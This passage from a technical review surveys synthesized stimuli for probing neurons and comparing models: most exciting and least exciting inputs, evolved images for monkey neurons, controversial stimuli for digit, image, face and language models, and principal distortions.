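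The test also depended on the experimenters finding the same neurons on different days. They matched cells by position in a three-dimensional scan and checked that matched cells responded similarly to repeated photographs. A mismatch would mostly have hidden the MEIs' advantage, because an image made for one neuron usually does little to drive another.

A most exciting input (MEI) does not describe a neuron's tuning. When Walker and colleagues used the MEIs as pixel weights to predict responses, the MEIs predicted them less accurately than the linear receptive fields did.

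### Stretch and one-hot goals in macaque V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used synthesized images to control neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area, in macaque monkeys. They had in mind two doubts about deep networks: researchers had mostly evaluated them on the same kind of images used to fit them, and critics had argued that such complicated models don't amount to an understanding of vision. The control experiment addresses the first doubt directly, because it tests whether a network fitted to ordinary images also predicts V4 responses to very unusual ones. It answers the second only in the practical sense that the model lets an experimenter do something new.

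*Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018) describes recordings from 75 sites in two monkeys. A site is the area around one electrode, which may pick up several neurons. The encoding model used a fitted mapping to predict each site's response from features in a middle layer of AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. The monkeys saw 640 images of rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds, and half of these were used to fit the mapping.

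The team set two goals. For "stretch", the search raised the predicted response of one site as far as possible, from five random starts. For "one-hot", it raised one site's response while holding all the other recorded sites at their response to random static. Many of the sites responded to overlapping parts of the image, so the search couldn't simply put the pattern where only one site would respond to it.

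Of the 62 sites that stayed reliable across days, 41 responded more strongly to at least one of their five stretch images than to any of the 640 original images. Another 13 came within 5 percent of their maximum for the original images. This comparison depends on the size of the natural set. If strong natural stimuli are as rare for V4 sites as they were for the mouse neurons, 640 images will often contain none, and a response above the "natural maximum" is then only above the maximum for a rather poor sample.

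One-hot control fell well short of its goal. For 21 of the 62 sites, the search found no image predicted to raise the target's response above its response to static while restraining the other sites. Only 19 targets exceeded their previous maximum, although each had one chance to do so, with a single one-hot image, rather than five. The one-hot images did generally lower the activity of the other sites compared with the stretch images. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, describe their control of whole populations as "not yet perfect" and expect more accurate networks to improve it.

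Better networks would reduce the shortfall only where errors in the model cause it. If two neurons respond almost identically to every image, no image can drive one and leave the other at rest.

### Searching with live responses

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues at Harvard (2019) used the neuron's own firing to guide the search instead of a fitted model, as Harth and Tzanakou had done with Alopex. Most of their recordings came from inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to faces, bodies or places.

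What made the search practical was a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers (a code) into a colour image. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has nearly 200,000 colour values, so the codes form a far smaller space. The generator also acts as an image prior, a constraint that keeps synthesized images closer to natural ones than free pixels would be. The preprint, *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, gives the procedure:

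1. Start with 40 codes that produce random grey textures.
2. Show the 40 images to the monkey and count the spikes that each one draws.
3. Keep the ten best codes, and make 30 new ones by combining codes and changing them at random, with preference for codes that drew more spikes.
4. Repeat for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

In 33 of 35 experiments on IT sites in five monkeys, firing to the synthesized images rose significantly over the generations. For one neuron it rose by about 52 spikes per second. The final image showed a brown object topped by a smaller pinkish round area with dark spots. Two days later, Ponce and colleagues also tested the neuron on 2,550 natural images. Of these, images of monkeys and monkey faces drove it most strongly, but the late synthesized images drove it far more strongly still.

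In a test done entirely in the animal, the monkey's neuron responded more to a synthesized image that few people would call a face than to any of the photographs of faces. This casts doubt on the label "responds to monkey faces". A defender of the label could say that the image is an exaggerated face, and because no one wrote down a prediction in advance, the test can't show whether that reply is fair.

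Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, repeated the approach with a more efficient search in over 250 experiments on two monkeys. They compared the final images with reference images chosen in advance for driving the site well. At the border of V1 and V2, an early visual area next to V1, the final images drove significantly stronger responses in 97 percent of experiments on one monkey and 89 percent on the other. In V4 the rates were 79 and 67 percent, and in IT they were 61 and 55 percent. These rates may somewhat overstate the method's success, because the monkeys saw the same reference images throughout the session and responses to them declined slightly as the neurons adapted.

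A live search measures every response, so it doesn't depend on the accuracy of an encoding model. But it needs many measurements. The search for the monkey-face neuron took 8,400 presentations over 210 generations to produce an optimum for one neuron, while Walker and colleagues used 6,000 presentations to fit a model of thousands of neurons. A live search is also limited to images the generator can produce, and it doesn't produce a function that predicts responses to other images. Ponce and colleagues did find that a new image's similarity to the synthesized one, as measured by a trained network, helped predict the neuron's response.

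Researchers can check a search for images that strongly drive a unit by running it on artificial units, whose responses to huge image sets they can measure for comparison. For most of the artificial units they tried, Ponce and colleagues found images that drove the unit more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated the method systematically in the same way.

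### Why a good prediction does not single out a model

Showing a neuron its MEI is a fairly severe test, in Mayo's sense, of the model's prediction for that image. The search selects images with high predicted responses, so it favours images for which the prediction is too high. If the neuron still responds strongly, the model has extrapolated correctly from photographs to that image.

Other models might have passed as well, just as both accounts of the car unit predicted a full response to a complete car. In the work that began with Hubel and Wiesel, a simple cell responds to stripes only if the light and dark bars fall in the right places, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall. With the two Gabor filters from before, the standard formulas (ignoring negative values) are

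simple: S(x) = g₁·x

complex: C(x) = √[(g₁·x)² + (g₂·x)²]

A simple cell and a complex cell would both give the maximum possible response, ρG, to x = ρg₁/G, so the neuron's response to that image doesn't show which type it is. The response to the second Gabor, x = ρg₂/G, does, because a simple cell should not respond to it, while a complex cell should respond with ρG again.

Work with photographs hints at the same problem in the cortex generally. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, though one MEI would suggest at most one of these.

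### Varying the image while the response stays high

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, looked for images other than the MEI that drive a neuron well. For each neuron, they synthesized 20 images whose pixels differed from one another as much as possible, with each image predicted to draw at least 85 percent of the response to the MEI. For simulated simple cells, the method produced 20 near-copies of one Gabor. For simulated complex cells, it produced Gabors with shifted stripes, as expected.

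Ding and colleagues first tested whether these images would all drive real neurons, as the digital twin predicted. They showed the sets to eight mice and recorded from 500 of the neurons the images were made for. On average, the images drew 75 percent of the response to the MEI, compared with the predicted 85 percent. The shortfall is statistically reliable but not surprising. The search makes the images as different from each other as the predicted response allows, so it tends to select images whose effect the model overestimates.

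Ding and colleagues used two controls to rule out simpler explanations. The first tested whether any image fairly close to the MEI would work as well as the varied inputs. When they changed the MEI in random directions, by less than the varied inputs differed from it, responses fell to 55 percent of those to the varied inputs. Natural patches that were equally close drew 63 percent. The second control tested whether the mouse could see the differences between the images. A classifier trained on the combined activity of many V1 neurons could tell two varied inputs apart in typically 80 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance.

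In many neurons the variation followed a pattern. One part of the image stayed the same across the set, and the rest looked like different crops from a single sheet of texture. Ding and colleagues turned this impression into two hypotheses that make different predictions:

- Full texture: the neuron responds to any crop of its texture, across its whole receptive field.
- Partial texture: it responds to any crop in one part of the receptive field, but only to one fixed pattern in the other part.

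For each hypothesis, the researchers built images that should drive the neuron if the hypothesis were true, and they showed both kinds to the mice. The full-texture images evoked 31 percent of the response to the varied inputs, and the partial-texture images evoked 86 percent. This refutes the full-texture hypothesis for most of the neurons tested. The researchers had mainly chosen neurons whose varied inputs differed a lot, but a second test on randomly selected neurons that responded reliably gave similar results.

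The partial-texture hypothesis, which Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance, passed a direct test against a rival hypothesis that made a different prediction. The experimenters built stimuli from both hypotheses. Blanking out either part of the MEI also lowered the response in the animal, to 74 percent without the fixed part and 33 percent without the variable part. These tests don't exclude every other account of how the two parts combine, but an account that ignores either part has to explain why removing that part lowers the response.

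Ding and colleagues propose that such neurons detect the edges of objects where fine texture meets coarser texture, but this explanation has weaker support. To test it, they ran over a million crops of bird photographs through the digital twin, then repeated the test with bird and background replaced by stripes of various widths and orientations. With the striped images, 99 percent of the model neurons had their strongest predicted response to an image with a boundary, compared with 17 percent of simulated simple cells. The mice never saw these images, so the conclusion depends on the twin accurately predicting responses to bird-shaped stripe patterns, which differ from both the training photographs and the images tested in the animal.

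This work would have been hard to do without synthesized images. Ding and colleagues also searched 41 million natural crops, and on average only 0.006 percent of them were predicted to drive a neuron as strongly as the varied inputs. Only 37 percent of the neurons had more than 20 such crops. No recording session could include a search of that size, so even a study restricted to natural images would have needed the digital twin to find suitable ones.

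The MICrONS dataset combines recordings from a mouse's neurons with an electron-microscope map of the connections between them. Making the map destroys the tissue, so researchers could not go back and test images on those neurons. Ding and colleagues used a digital twin of the mouse and found that neurons tended to be more tolerant of variation than the neurons that fed into them. They checked the method, but not this finding, in three other mice, where varied inputs made in the same indirect way drew 80 percent of the response to the MEI.

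### Inputs that suppress a neuron

Gradient descent on the same model finds the image with the lowest predicted response. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) call this image the least exciting input in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. They used it to question the view that a neuron fires for one feature and stays silent otherwise. On that view, inhibition is usually broad and unselective, so the images that drive a neuron least should have nothing in common, whereas those images should look alike if certain features suppress the neuron.

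An image can lower a neuron's activity only if the neuron is already active. Karantzas and colleagues recorded from V1 and V4 in macaques and found that many neurons fired steadily while the monkey looked at a grey screen. They analysed mainly these neurons, using separate digital twins for the two areas. All the images for a given neuron had the same overall contrast energy within its receptive field, because a faint image would otherwise have been an easy way to lower the response.

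The least exciting images had clear structure. In V1 they differed from the most exciting ones in orientation, stripe width or texture, and in V4 they contained their own particular contours, colours and textures. A search through 1.2 million photographs supported this. For nearly all of these neurons, the ten photographs with the lowest predicted responses resembled one another more than they resembled random photographs, according to a similarity measure trained on human judgments. This was not the case for simulated complex cells.

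The recordings support part of this. For each neuron, Karantzas and colleagues took the photograph with the lowest predicted response from those withheld from training (75 for V1 and 150 for V4). The measured response to that photograph was usually below the neuron's activity during the grey screen. So the twins could identify, within a small set, photographs that suppressed a neuron rather than merely failing to excite it.

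However, the monkeys did not see the synthesized images. Karantzas and colleagues passed them to a second model, which also predicted extreme responses. For V4, the second model had a different architecture, which helps to rule out quirks of the first. But both models learned from the same recordings, and if those recordings contained too few images of some kind, both could make the same mistake. Walker and colleagues' test of the MEIs doesn't show that the predicted suppression is real, because a model can predict what excites a neuron accurately and what suppresses it poorly. Karantzas and colleagues also acknowledge that equal contrast energy doesn't guarantee equally effective contrast for a nonlinear neuron.

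They also propose that each such neuron's response varies along a line from the suppressing feature to the exciting one. They placed about 200,000 images by their similarity to the two extremes and fitted a plane to the predicted responses. In V4 this explained 23 percent of the variance on average, compared with 4 percent when random images replaced the extremes. They ran this test only in the digital twin. The result supports the claim that both features matter, but the two features leave most of the variance in such a neuron's predicted responses unexplained.

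### From single neurons to groups

Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, synthesized MEIs for more than 1,200 V4 neurons and checked examples in the animals. In V1, nearby neurons tend to respond to similar orientations. Willeke and colleagues asked whether nearby neurons in V4 share tuning to much more complex features, and concluded that they do.

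The check in the animals tested whether the MEIs drive the neurons they were made for. The claim about neighbouring neurons also depends on how similar their MEIs are, and the images may look alike partly because the neurons share the features of one model. In its published assessment of the study, the journal *eLife* calls the evidence generally solid but asks for more controls on why neurons appear similar and how far the results depend on modelling choices.

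If neurons do fall into groups, an experimenter might want a stimulus that identifies the group. Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering*, note that the one-hot goal often fails because a recording contains several neurons of the same type. They therefore search for an image or short video that drives one whole group and suppresses the others. For group c, out of K groups, the search maximizes

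J_c = log { exp(r̄_c/τ) / [(1/K) Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ/τ)] }

where r̄ₖ is the average predicted response of group k to the stimulus, centred on each neuron's receptive field. The constant τ, which they set to 1.6, determines how heavily a strong response in another group counts against the stimulus. With two groups that respond equally, J is 0 however strongly they respond. Average responses of 5 and 4 give 0.26, responses of 5 and 1 give 0.61, and J can never exceed log 2, or 0.69. The search therefore gains nothing from a stimulus that simply excites everything.

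Nobody knows the groups at the start, so the algorithm finds them along with the stimuli:

1. Assign the neurons to a few groups at random.
2. Optimize one stimulus for each group.
3. Move every neuron to the group whose stimulus drives it most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no neuron moves.
5. Try splitting each group, and keep the split if it raises the average of J over the groups.

These stimuli test the proposed grouping of neurons. If a group contains two kinds of neuron, no single stimulus will drive all its members well without also driving neurons outside the group, so J stays low. A high J is weaker evidence that the groups are natural kinds, because the algorithm can also divide a continuous range of neurons into groups that respond differently on average.

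Burg and colleagues applied the method to digital twins of 2,448 ganglion cells (the retina's output neurons) from mice, 167 from a marmoset, and 1,030 of the macaque V4 neurons. For the mouse retina, they could compare the groups with cell types that earlier researchers had identified using hand-designed stimuli, although a classifier had assigned those labels and made some errors. They tested the final stimuli on cells kept out of the optimization, which guards against fitting the stimuli to particular neurons, but errors in the twin could still affect the results for both sets of cells.

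Burg and colleagues report that the stimuli identify a cell's type about 20 percent faster than traditional methods, a figure that also comes from a simulation. They took each cell's average response from the twin and added random variation, with a spread estimated from repeated recordings. This accounts for noisy neurons, but not for neurons whose average response to the new stimulus differs from the twin's prediction.

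## Controversial stimuli, 2019 to 2025

Once networks could predict responses to photographs well, researchers had several good models and no easy way to choose between them. *Let's disagree to agree* (Cheung, Grant and colleagues, 2024) points to growing evidence that vision systems trained on large datasets learn similar representations, even when their architectures and training procedures differ. Comparing such models on ordinary photographs therefore tends not to separate them. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) proposed separating them with images that two classifiers confidently put into different classes. People then report what they see in the images.

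A classifier can be clearly more accurate than another without working more like human vision. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. This works because owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a network would match people's answers on nearly every photograph while using traces that people can't see.

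### A score for disagreement

The statistically ideal stimulus would be the one expected to reduce entropy the most, as in Box and Hill's criterion. Golan and colleagues thought this too difficult for complex networks without strong assumptions, so they used a simpler score. For models A and B and two classes y_a and y_b, an image x gets the score

c(x) = min{ p_A(y_a | x), p_B(y_b | x) }

where p_A(y_a | x) is the probability that model A assigns to class y_a. Suppose that y_a is the digit 7 and y_b is the digit 3. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and B gives 0.6 to a 3, the score is 0.6. Because the score is a minimum, the search can't raise it by making one model ever more confident while the other stays undecided.

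This version assumes that no model gives a high probability to both classes at once. That holds for most classifiers, whose probabilities add up to 1. But a person may see two digits in an odd image, or none, so Golan and colleagues gave every model a separate probability for each class. Two models could then both assign 0.95 to a 3 and 0.95 to a 7. They would agree completely, yet the score would be 0.95. The corrected score has four terms:

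c(x) = min{ p_A(y_a | x), 1 − p_A(y_b | x), p_B(y_b | x), 1 − p_B(y_a | x) }

In the example, two of the terms are now 0.05, and so is the score. An image was used only if its score was at least 0.75, which requires each model to give at least 0.75 to its own class and at most 0.25 to the other model's class.

Climbing this score directly works poorly. Each probability comes from an unbounded number called a logit, l, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−l)), and the slope of that curve is p(1 − p). At l = −10 the slope is about 0.00005, so the gradient almost vanishes wherever a model is confident that a class is absent. A strict minimum also ignores three of the four terms at each step. Golan and colleagues therefore maximized a smooth version over the logits:

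c̃(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(−α·tᵢ), with t = { l_A(y_a | x), −l_A(y_b | x), l_B(y_b | x), −l_B(y_a | x) }

The minus signs inside t replace "1 − p", because the logit of 1 − p is −l. All four terms now affect the gradient, and the smallest affects it most. If the terms are 2, 2.5, 4 and 5, the smallest has 56 percent of the weight at α = 1 and 99 percent at α = 10.

The search then goes as follows:

1. Fill the image with random static.
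2. Follow the gradient of c̃ until it stops rising, first with α = 1, then 10, then 100.
3. If c is still below 0.85, start again from new static, up to five times.
4. Keep the image only if c reaches 0.75.

The search starts from random noise, so anything recognizable in the final image comes from the models, not the starting picture. One of the digit models had no usable formula for its gradient, so for the digits Golan and colleagues estimated every gradient by nudging each of the 784 pixels up and down, which takes 1,568 evaluations of the score per step.

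### What the score guarantees

If an image reaches the threshold, no human response to it can agree with both models. Model A's rating for 7 is at least 0.75 and model B's is at most 0.25, so any human rating must differ from at least one of them by 0.25 or more. No controversial image exists if both models assign exactly the same images to the two classes, and Golan and colleagues found none for some combinations of models and digits.

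Controversial stimuli are most closely related to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Identifying a misclassification requires knowing the true label. Researchers usually assume that small changes to the pixels leave the label the same. This assumption becomes unreliable for larger changes, because people may also come to see what the network detects, in which case the network has made no mistake.

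This assumption is unnecessary when two models disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong. Every controversial stimulus is therefore an adversarial example for at least one of them. People only have to judge which model is wrong, and they do so once, after the search has finished. An adversarial example is not always a controversial stimulus, because it may fool both models in the same way and leave them in agreement.

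The guarantee applies to the particular networks in the search. Another training run of the same design, from different random starting weights, might classify the image differently. Golan and colleagues tested one trained copy of each model and acknowledge that the quirks of a copy can lower its score. A failure is therefore direct evidence against that copy, only indirect evidence against the theory it represents, and not evidence against neural networks in general. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) make this last point in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, their reply to Bowers and colleagues, where they describe networks as a language for expressing hypotheses.

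### Digits and small photographs

The first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digit recognition, all trained on the standard MNIST dataset. Six were discriminative, meaning they had only learned to map images to labels. Two of these six had also undergone adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed images. Another two models were generative. They model what images of each digit look like and classify a new image as the digit that best accounts for it. The simpler one, a Gaussian kernel density estimator, compares the image's pixels with those of the training images. The other, Analysis by Synthesis, has a separate network for each digit. The ninth model classified an image by how well it could reconstruct it as each digit.

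None of the nine models made errors on more than about 3 percent of ordinary test digits, but they did much worse on the controversial images. When both models in a pair were discriminative, most of the images were unrecognizable to people. This was true even for a network whose training set was four-fifths letters, scrambled digits and other images that contain no digit. When a discriminative model was paired with a generative one, the image almost always looked like the digit that the generative model had detected.

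Golan and colleagues selected 20 images for each of the 36 pairs of models, 720 in all, and added 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty people rated every image for the probability that it contained each of the ten digits, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 percent. A model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and each person's 8,200 ratings, averaged over the 30 people.

The second experiment compared seven models using CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, horses and trucks. Two groups of 30 people took part. Each group rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs, with a new set for the second group, and the two groups gave nearly identical results. The strongest model was the Joint Energy Model, a hybrid that learns both to classify images and which images are likely.

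These are the average correlations that Golan and colleagues report for some of the models:

| Model | All images | Controversial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits** | | | |
| Analysis by Synthesis (generative) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Capsule network, by reconstruction | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian density estimator (generative) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Small VGG (discriminative) | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
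| **Photographs** | | | |
| Joint Energy Model (hybrid) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned VGG-16 (discriminative) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Wide-ResNet (discriminative) | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The rankings change when only the ordinary images are counted. Analysis by Synthesis, which ranked first overall for digits, falls below all the discriminative models, and for photographs the fine-tuned VGG-16 rises above the Joint Energy Model. A correct model of human recognition should rank first on both kinds of image, but no model did. Every model also fell significantly short of the noise ceiling, which Golan and colleagues estimated by predicting each person's ratings from the average of the others. The overall ranking also depends on the mix of images. Nearly nine in ten were controversial, and a large enough share of ordinary images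 would have reversed the ranking for digits.

Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition includes some generative inference. For digits, the evidence is fairly good. They checked by eye, without a new experiment, whether the winning model's advantage came from having one network per digit, and found that ten separate discriminative networks did no better than one. For photographs, the evidence is weaker. The purely generative model came last. The Joint Energy Model, a hybrid, has the same architecture as the Wide-ResNet, so architecture can't explain the gap between them. But the hybrid also adjusts its first-layer representation in 20 extra steps for each image it classifies, which could explain the gap. On the controversial images alone, its lead over the adversarially trained networks, which are discriminative, was not significant.

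In pilot runs for the second experiment, some people rated everything that wasn't a natural photograph as zero. The final instructions therefore told participants that every image contained a hint of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting the hard ones. This probably made the ratings more informative, but it also discouraged the answer "nothing", which would have counted against both models whenever both were confident.

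### Two wrong models and a third one

Both models are wrong about the meaningless digit images, so these images satisfy the guarantee in the least helpful way. It seems to be common for all the models to be wrong. In an interview in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong." He adds that some are clearly less wrong than others, a difference the correlations measure.

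A disagreement search can only distinguish between the models it is given, so it can't reveal a mistake they all share. Someone has to notice the mistake or add a model that doesn't make it.

Images optimized for models A and B can also mislead about a third model, C. The search controls only how A and B respond, so the images are more or less arbitrary for C, which may do well just because they weren't optimized against it. The 2020 design partly corrects for this by using every pair of models, so that each digit model was a target in 160 of the 720 images. The correction is imperfect if some models are very similar. An image that fools one version of VGG will often fool another, so a model that resembles others in the set faces more images that are hard for it. A new model tested on the old images has an unfair advantage because none of them were optimized against it, so a fair test requires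 new controversial images that target it.

### Faces and judgments of similarity

People's judgments of how different two faces look are more detailed than class labels. A network can predict these judgments from the distance between the activity patterns that the two faces produce in one of its layers. Earlier researchers had found that several quite different models predicted such judgments almost perfectly. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) looked for faces for which six networks would predict different judgments.

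All six networks used the VGG-16 architecture but differed in their training. One classified objects. Two identified people, and two compressed and reconstructed faces; in each pair, one network was trained on photographs and the other on synthetic faces. The sixth did inverse rendering, which means it took a picture of a face and recovered the settings of the graphics program that had drawn it. That program, the Basel Face Model, also served as the image prior. The search changed the program's settings for three-dimensional shape and skin texture instead of individual pixels, so every stimulus was recognizably a face.

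This time the search optimized a whole set of stimuli, ξ, using Bayesian experimental design. Each model m in turn stands in for the human participants, and the objective is

U(ξ) = Σ_m p(m) · f(own_m − rival_m), with f(z) = −e^(−10z)

Here own_m is the correlation between the judgments that model m generates and the predictions of a second trained copy of m, rival_m is the best correlation that any other model achieves with the same judgments, and p(m) is the prior probability of model m. The function f gives the worst cases the most weight in the search. Raising a model's advantage from −0.1, where a rival predicts its judgments better than its second copy does, to 0.1 adds 2.35 to its term, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 adds only 0.32.

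The second copy guards against the quirks of single training runs, because a set on which two copies of the same network disagree gets a low own_m. Nobody knows in advance which layer corresponds best to human judgment, so the full objective averages over the layers that might have generated the data and lets every rival use its best layer. T-optimality similarly fits the rival model as well as possible before measuring the gap.

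Golan and colleagues compared three sets of 72 face pairs, each with 30 participants. In every trial, people arranged six pairs along a line from "identical" to "maximally different". One set was random, and another was systematic, with distances between the faces spread evenly from zero to the maximum. Neither set identified a single best network. On the third set, which was controversial, the inverse-rendering network predicted people's judgments significantly better than each of the other five. A second controversial set, optimized from a different random start, gave the same result.

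The systematic set is the most useful comparison. People agreed closely about those faces, so noise doesn't explain why the models scored about the same. All six came close to the noise ceiling, and a researcher who had tested only one would have concluded that it was nearly right. Golan and colleagues liken controversial stimuli to a magnifying glass and advise using the scores to compare models, not as absolute grades.

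They also point out that the winning network, an inverse-rendering network, had an advantage because it had learned to recover the settings of the same program that drew the test faces. It was the only network that had learned the settings the search was changing. Two of the losing networks had also trained on synthetic faces, so familiarity with such faces can't be the whole explanation. A test with faces from another generator would settle whether this training explains the win.

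In *Face-Off*, Guo, Golan and colleagues applied the method to brain activity. They used functional MRI to record from the right fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds strongly to faces, while one participant viewed 24 controversial faces and 24 control faces that varied as widely as possible in shape and texture. For each set, they computed how dissimilar the brain's response patterns were for every pair of faces and compared these dissimilarities with those each network predicted. On the controversial faces, the inverse-rendering network again outperformed the other five, and four of the six networks fell significantly below the noise ceiling. On the control faces, no network outperformed all the others.

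This result is preliminary because it comes from one person and the same favourable generator. The controversial faces also had a higher noise ceiling than the control faces, which means the scanner could more easily tell apart the response patterns they evoked. Part of their advantage may come from better measurements rather than from the disagreement between models. In the behavioural study, the systematic set rules out that explanation, because judgments of it were highly reliable and it still failed to separate the networks. The scanner study had no equally reliable control set.

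A review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte surveys recent work on optimized stimuli and relates it to Bayesian optimal design, according to Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026).

### Sentences

Gradient ascent relies on small changes, which are possible for pixels but not for words. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) therefore needed a discrete search to compare nine language models in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. The simplest two were tables of how often two-word and three-word sequences occur. Two were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. The other five were transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2), all small by the standards of later language models.

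Each model assigns a probability to any string of eight words. In every trial, people saw two such strings and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter in speech or writing. This is easier to do consistently than rating one sentence on an absolute scale. A controversial stimulus is a pair of sentences that two models rank in opposite orders.

Golan and colleagues first tried pairs of sentences drawn at random from Reddit comments. All nine models tended to give the same sentence in each pair the higher probability, and they predicted the choices of 100 participants about equally well. Even the table of two-word sequences did quite well. The researchers then searched similar comments for pairs on which two models disagreed. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 gave the second sentence the higher probability,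 ELECTRA gave it to the first, and all ten people who saw the pair chose the first. Vernon Roche is a character in a series of video games, so the name may simply have appeared in GPT-2's training text.

With such pairs, only GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA stayed within reach of the noise ceiling. But the collection contained only sentences that someone had happened to write. With the shared vocabulary of 29,157 words, there are about 5 × 10³⁵ possible eight-word strings, so the researchers also constructed sentences. They started from a natural sentence n and replaced words one after another to solve

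minimize p_A(s), subject to p_B(s) ≥ p_B(n)

where s is the new sentence. Model A comes to reject the sentence while model B finds it at least as probable as the original. Then the models swap roles. From "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", the search that lowered GPT-2's probability and protected ELECTRA's arrived at "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". With the roles reversed, it arrived at "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". Each starting sentence gives two synthetic ones, and these two make up a controversial pair.

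The models' scores differed more on the synthetic pairs. One of the recurrent networks and both frequency tables scored far below 50 percent, meaning that people mostly chose the sentence these models had ranked lower. Every model except GPT-2 was significantly below the noise ceiling. On these results alone, GPT-2 would have looked like an adequate model of these judgments.

A third kind of trial paired each synthetic sentence with the natural one it came from. The search had kept one model's rating of the synthetic sentence at least as high as its rating of the original, so if that model were correct, people would have chosen the synthetic sentence at least half the time. People systematically preferred the natural sentence, and all nine models scored below chance. These included GPT-2, so its success against the other eight had shown only that it was the best of the nine.

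This result conflicts with a report that GPT-2 explains nearly all the explainable variance in brain responses to natural sentences. Golan and colleagues offer two reasons. The brain study fitted a weighted sum of the network's internal activity to the recordings, and this fitting may pick out the parts that happen to match. Also, on natural sentences, a model can succeed with features that accompany the ones people use, just as the wheels hypothesis succeeds on photographs of cars.

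The study also shows that results depend heavily on how a researcher calculates a network's predictions. GPT-2 predicts from left to right, so the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. BERT, RoBERTa, XLM and ELECTRA have no such natural order, so Golan and colleagues filled in the eight words of each sentence in 100 random orders and averaged the logarithms of the resulting probabilities. A popular shortcut did slightly better on random pairs of natural sentences. But when they built new sentences on which the two calculations disagreed for the same network, people's judgments clearly favored the averaging method. GPT-2's overall lead could still be partly due to its simpler calculation, and the models also differed in their training text, so we can't tell from the ranking which property of GPT-2 made it more human-like.

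### Sensitivity to small changes

The experiments with digits, photographs and sentences needed separate stimuli for every pair of models, and the number of pairs grows quickly (nine models, for example, make 36 pairs). The search for controversial faces handled six networks at once, but it had to optimize a whole set of faces. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) compares any number of models with just two stimuli, but only in how strongly each model reacts to small changes in an image.

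Suppose that an image changes by a small distortion ε. To a first approximation the output of model A changes by J_A·ε, where J_A is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. The sensitivity of the model to ε is the length of that change,

d_A(ε) = ‖J_A·ε‖

This is the special case, for outputs with equal Gaussian noise, of a standard statistical measure called Fisher information, which determines how well an ideal observer could detect the distortion. Sensitivities aren't directly comparable between models, because one model's outputs may simply be larger numbers. Feather and colleagues therefore compare two distortions, u and v, within each model, and use the ratio

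R_A = log [ d_A(u) / d_A(v) ]

Multiplying all of a model's outputs by ten leaves R unchanged. The two distortions that make R vary the most across the models are called the "principal distortions", by analogy with principal component analysis. If the pairs (d(u), d(v)) for three models are (4, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 4), R is 1.39, 0 and −1.39, so the distortions separate the models well. If the pairs are (5, 5), (2, 2) and (1, 1), R is zero for all three, so the distortions fail to separate the models even though the models differ in overall sensitivity.

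An experimenter could find a person's ratio by measuring how strong each distortion has to be before the person notices it. The experimenter could then discard the models whose ratios are furthest from the person's, compute new distortions for the rest, and repeat. If every round removed half the models, the number of distortions needed would grow only logarithmically with the number of models.

Nobody has yet measured these thresholds. Feather and colleagues give only computed results and their visual impressions of the images. They compared AlexNet with ResNet50, a later and deeper network, on 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions in textured or high-contrast areas, and ResNet50 to distortions in smooth areas. They then added versions of both networks trained on images with altered textures, which makes a network rely less on texture. The principal distortions still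 separated the models by architecture. When they instead added adversarially trained versions, the distortions separated the models by training method, which suggests that adversarial training changes local sensitivity much more than training on altered textures does.

Without thresholds measured in people, these differences between networks don't show which network is closer to human vision. The method is also exact only for vanishingly small changes. If a model's response is highly nonlinear near the image, a distortion large enough for a person to see may affect the response quite differently than the method predicts.

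### Metamers and predicted sameness

A model can also be wrong about which images are equivalent. *MAME* describes metamers as inputs that differ physically but that a given system processes as the same. For a model with output f, they are two images x and x′ with

f(x) = f(x′) and x ≠ x′

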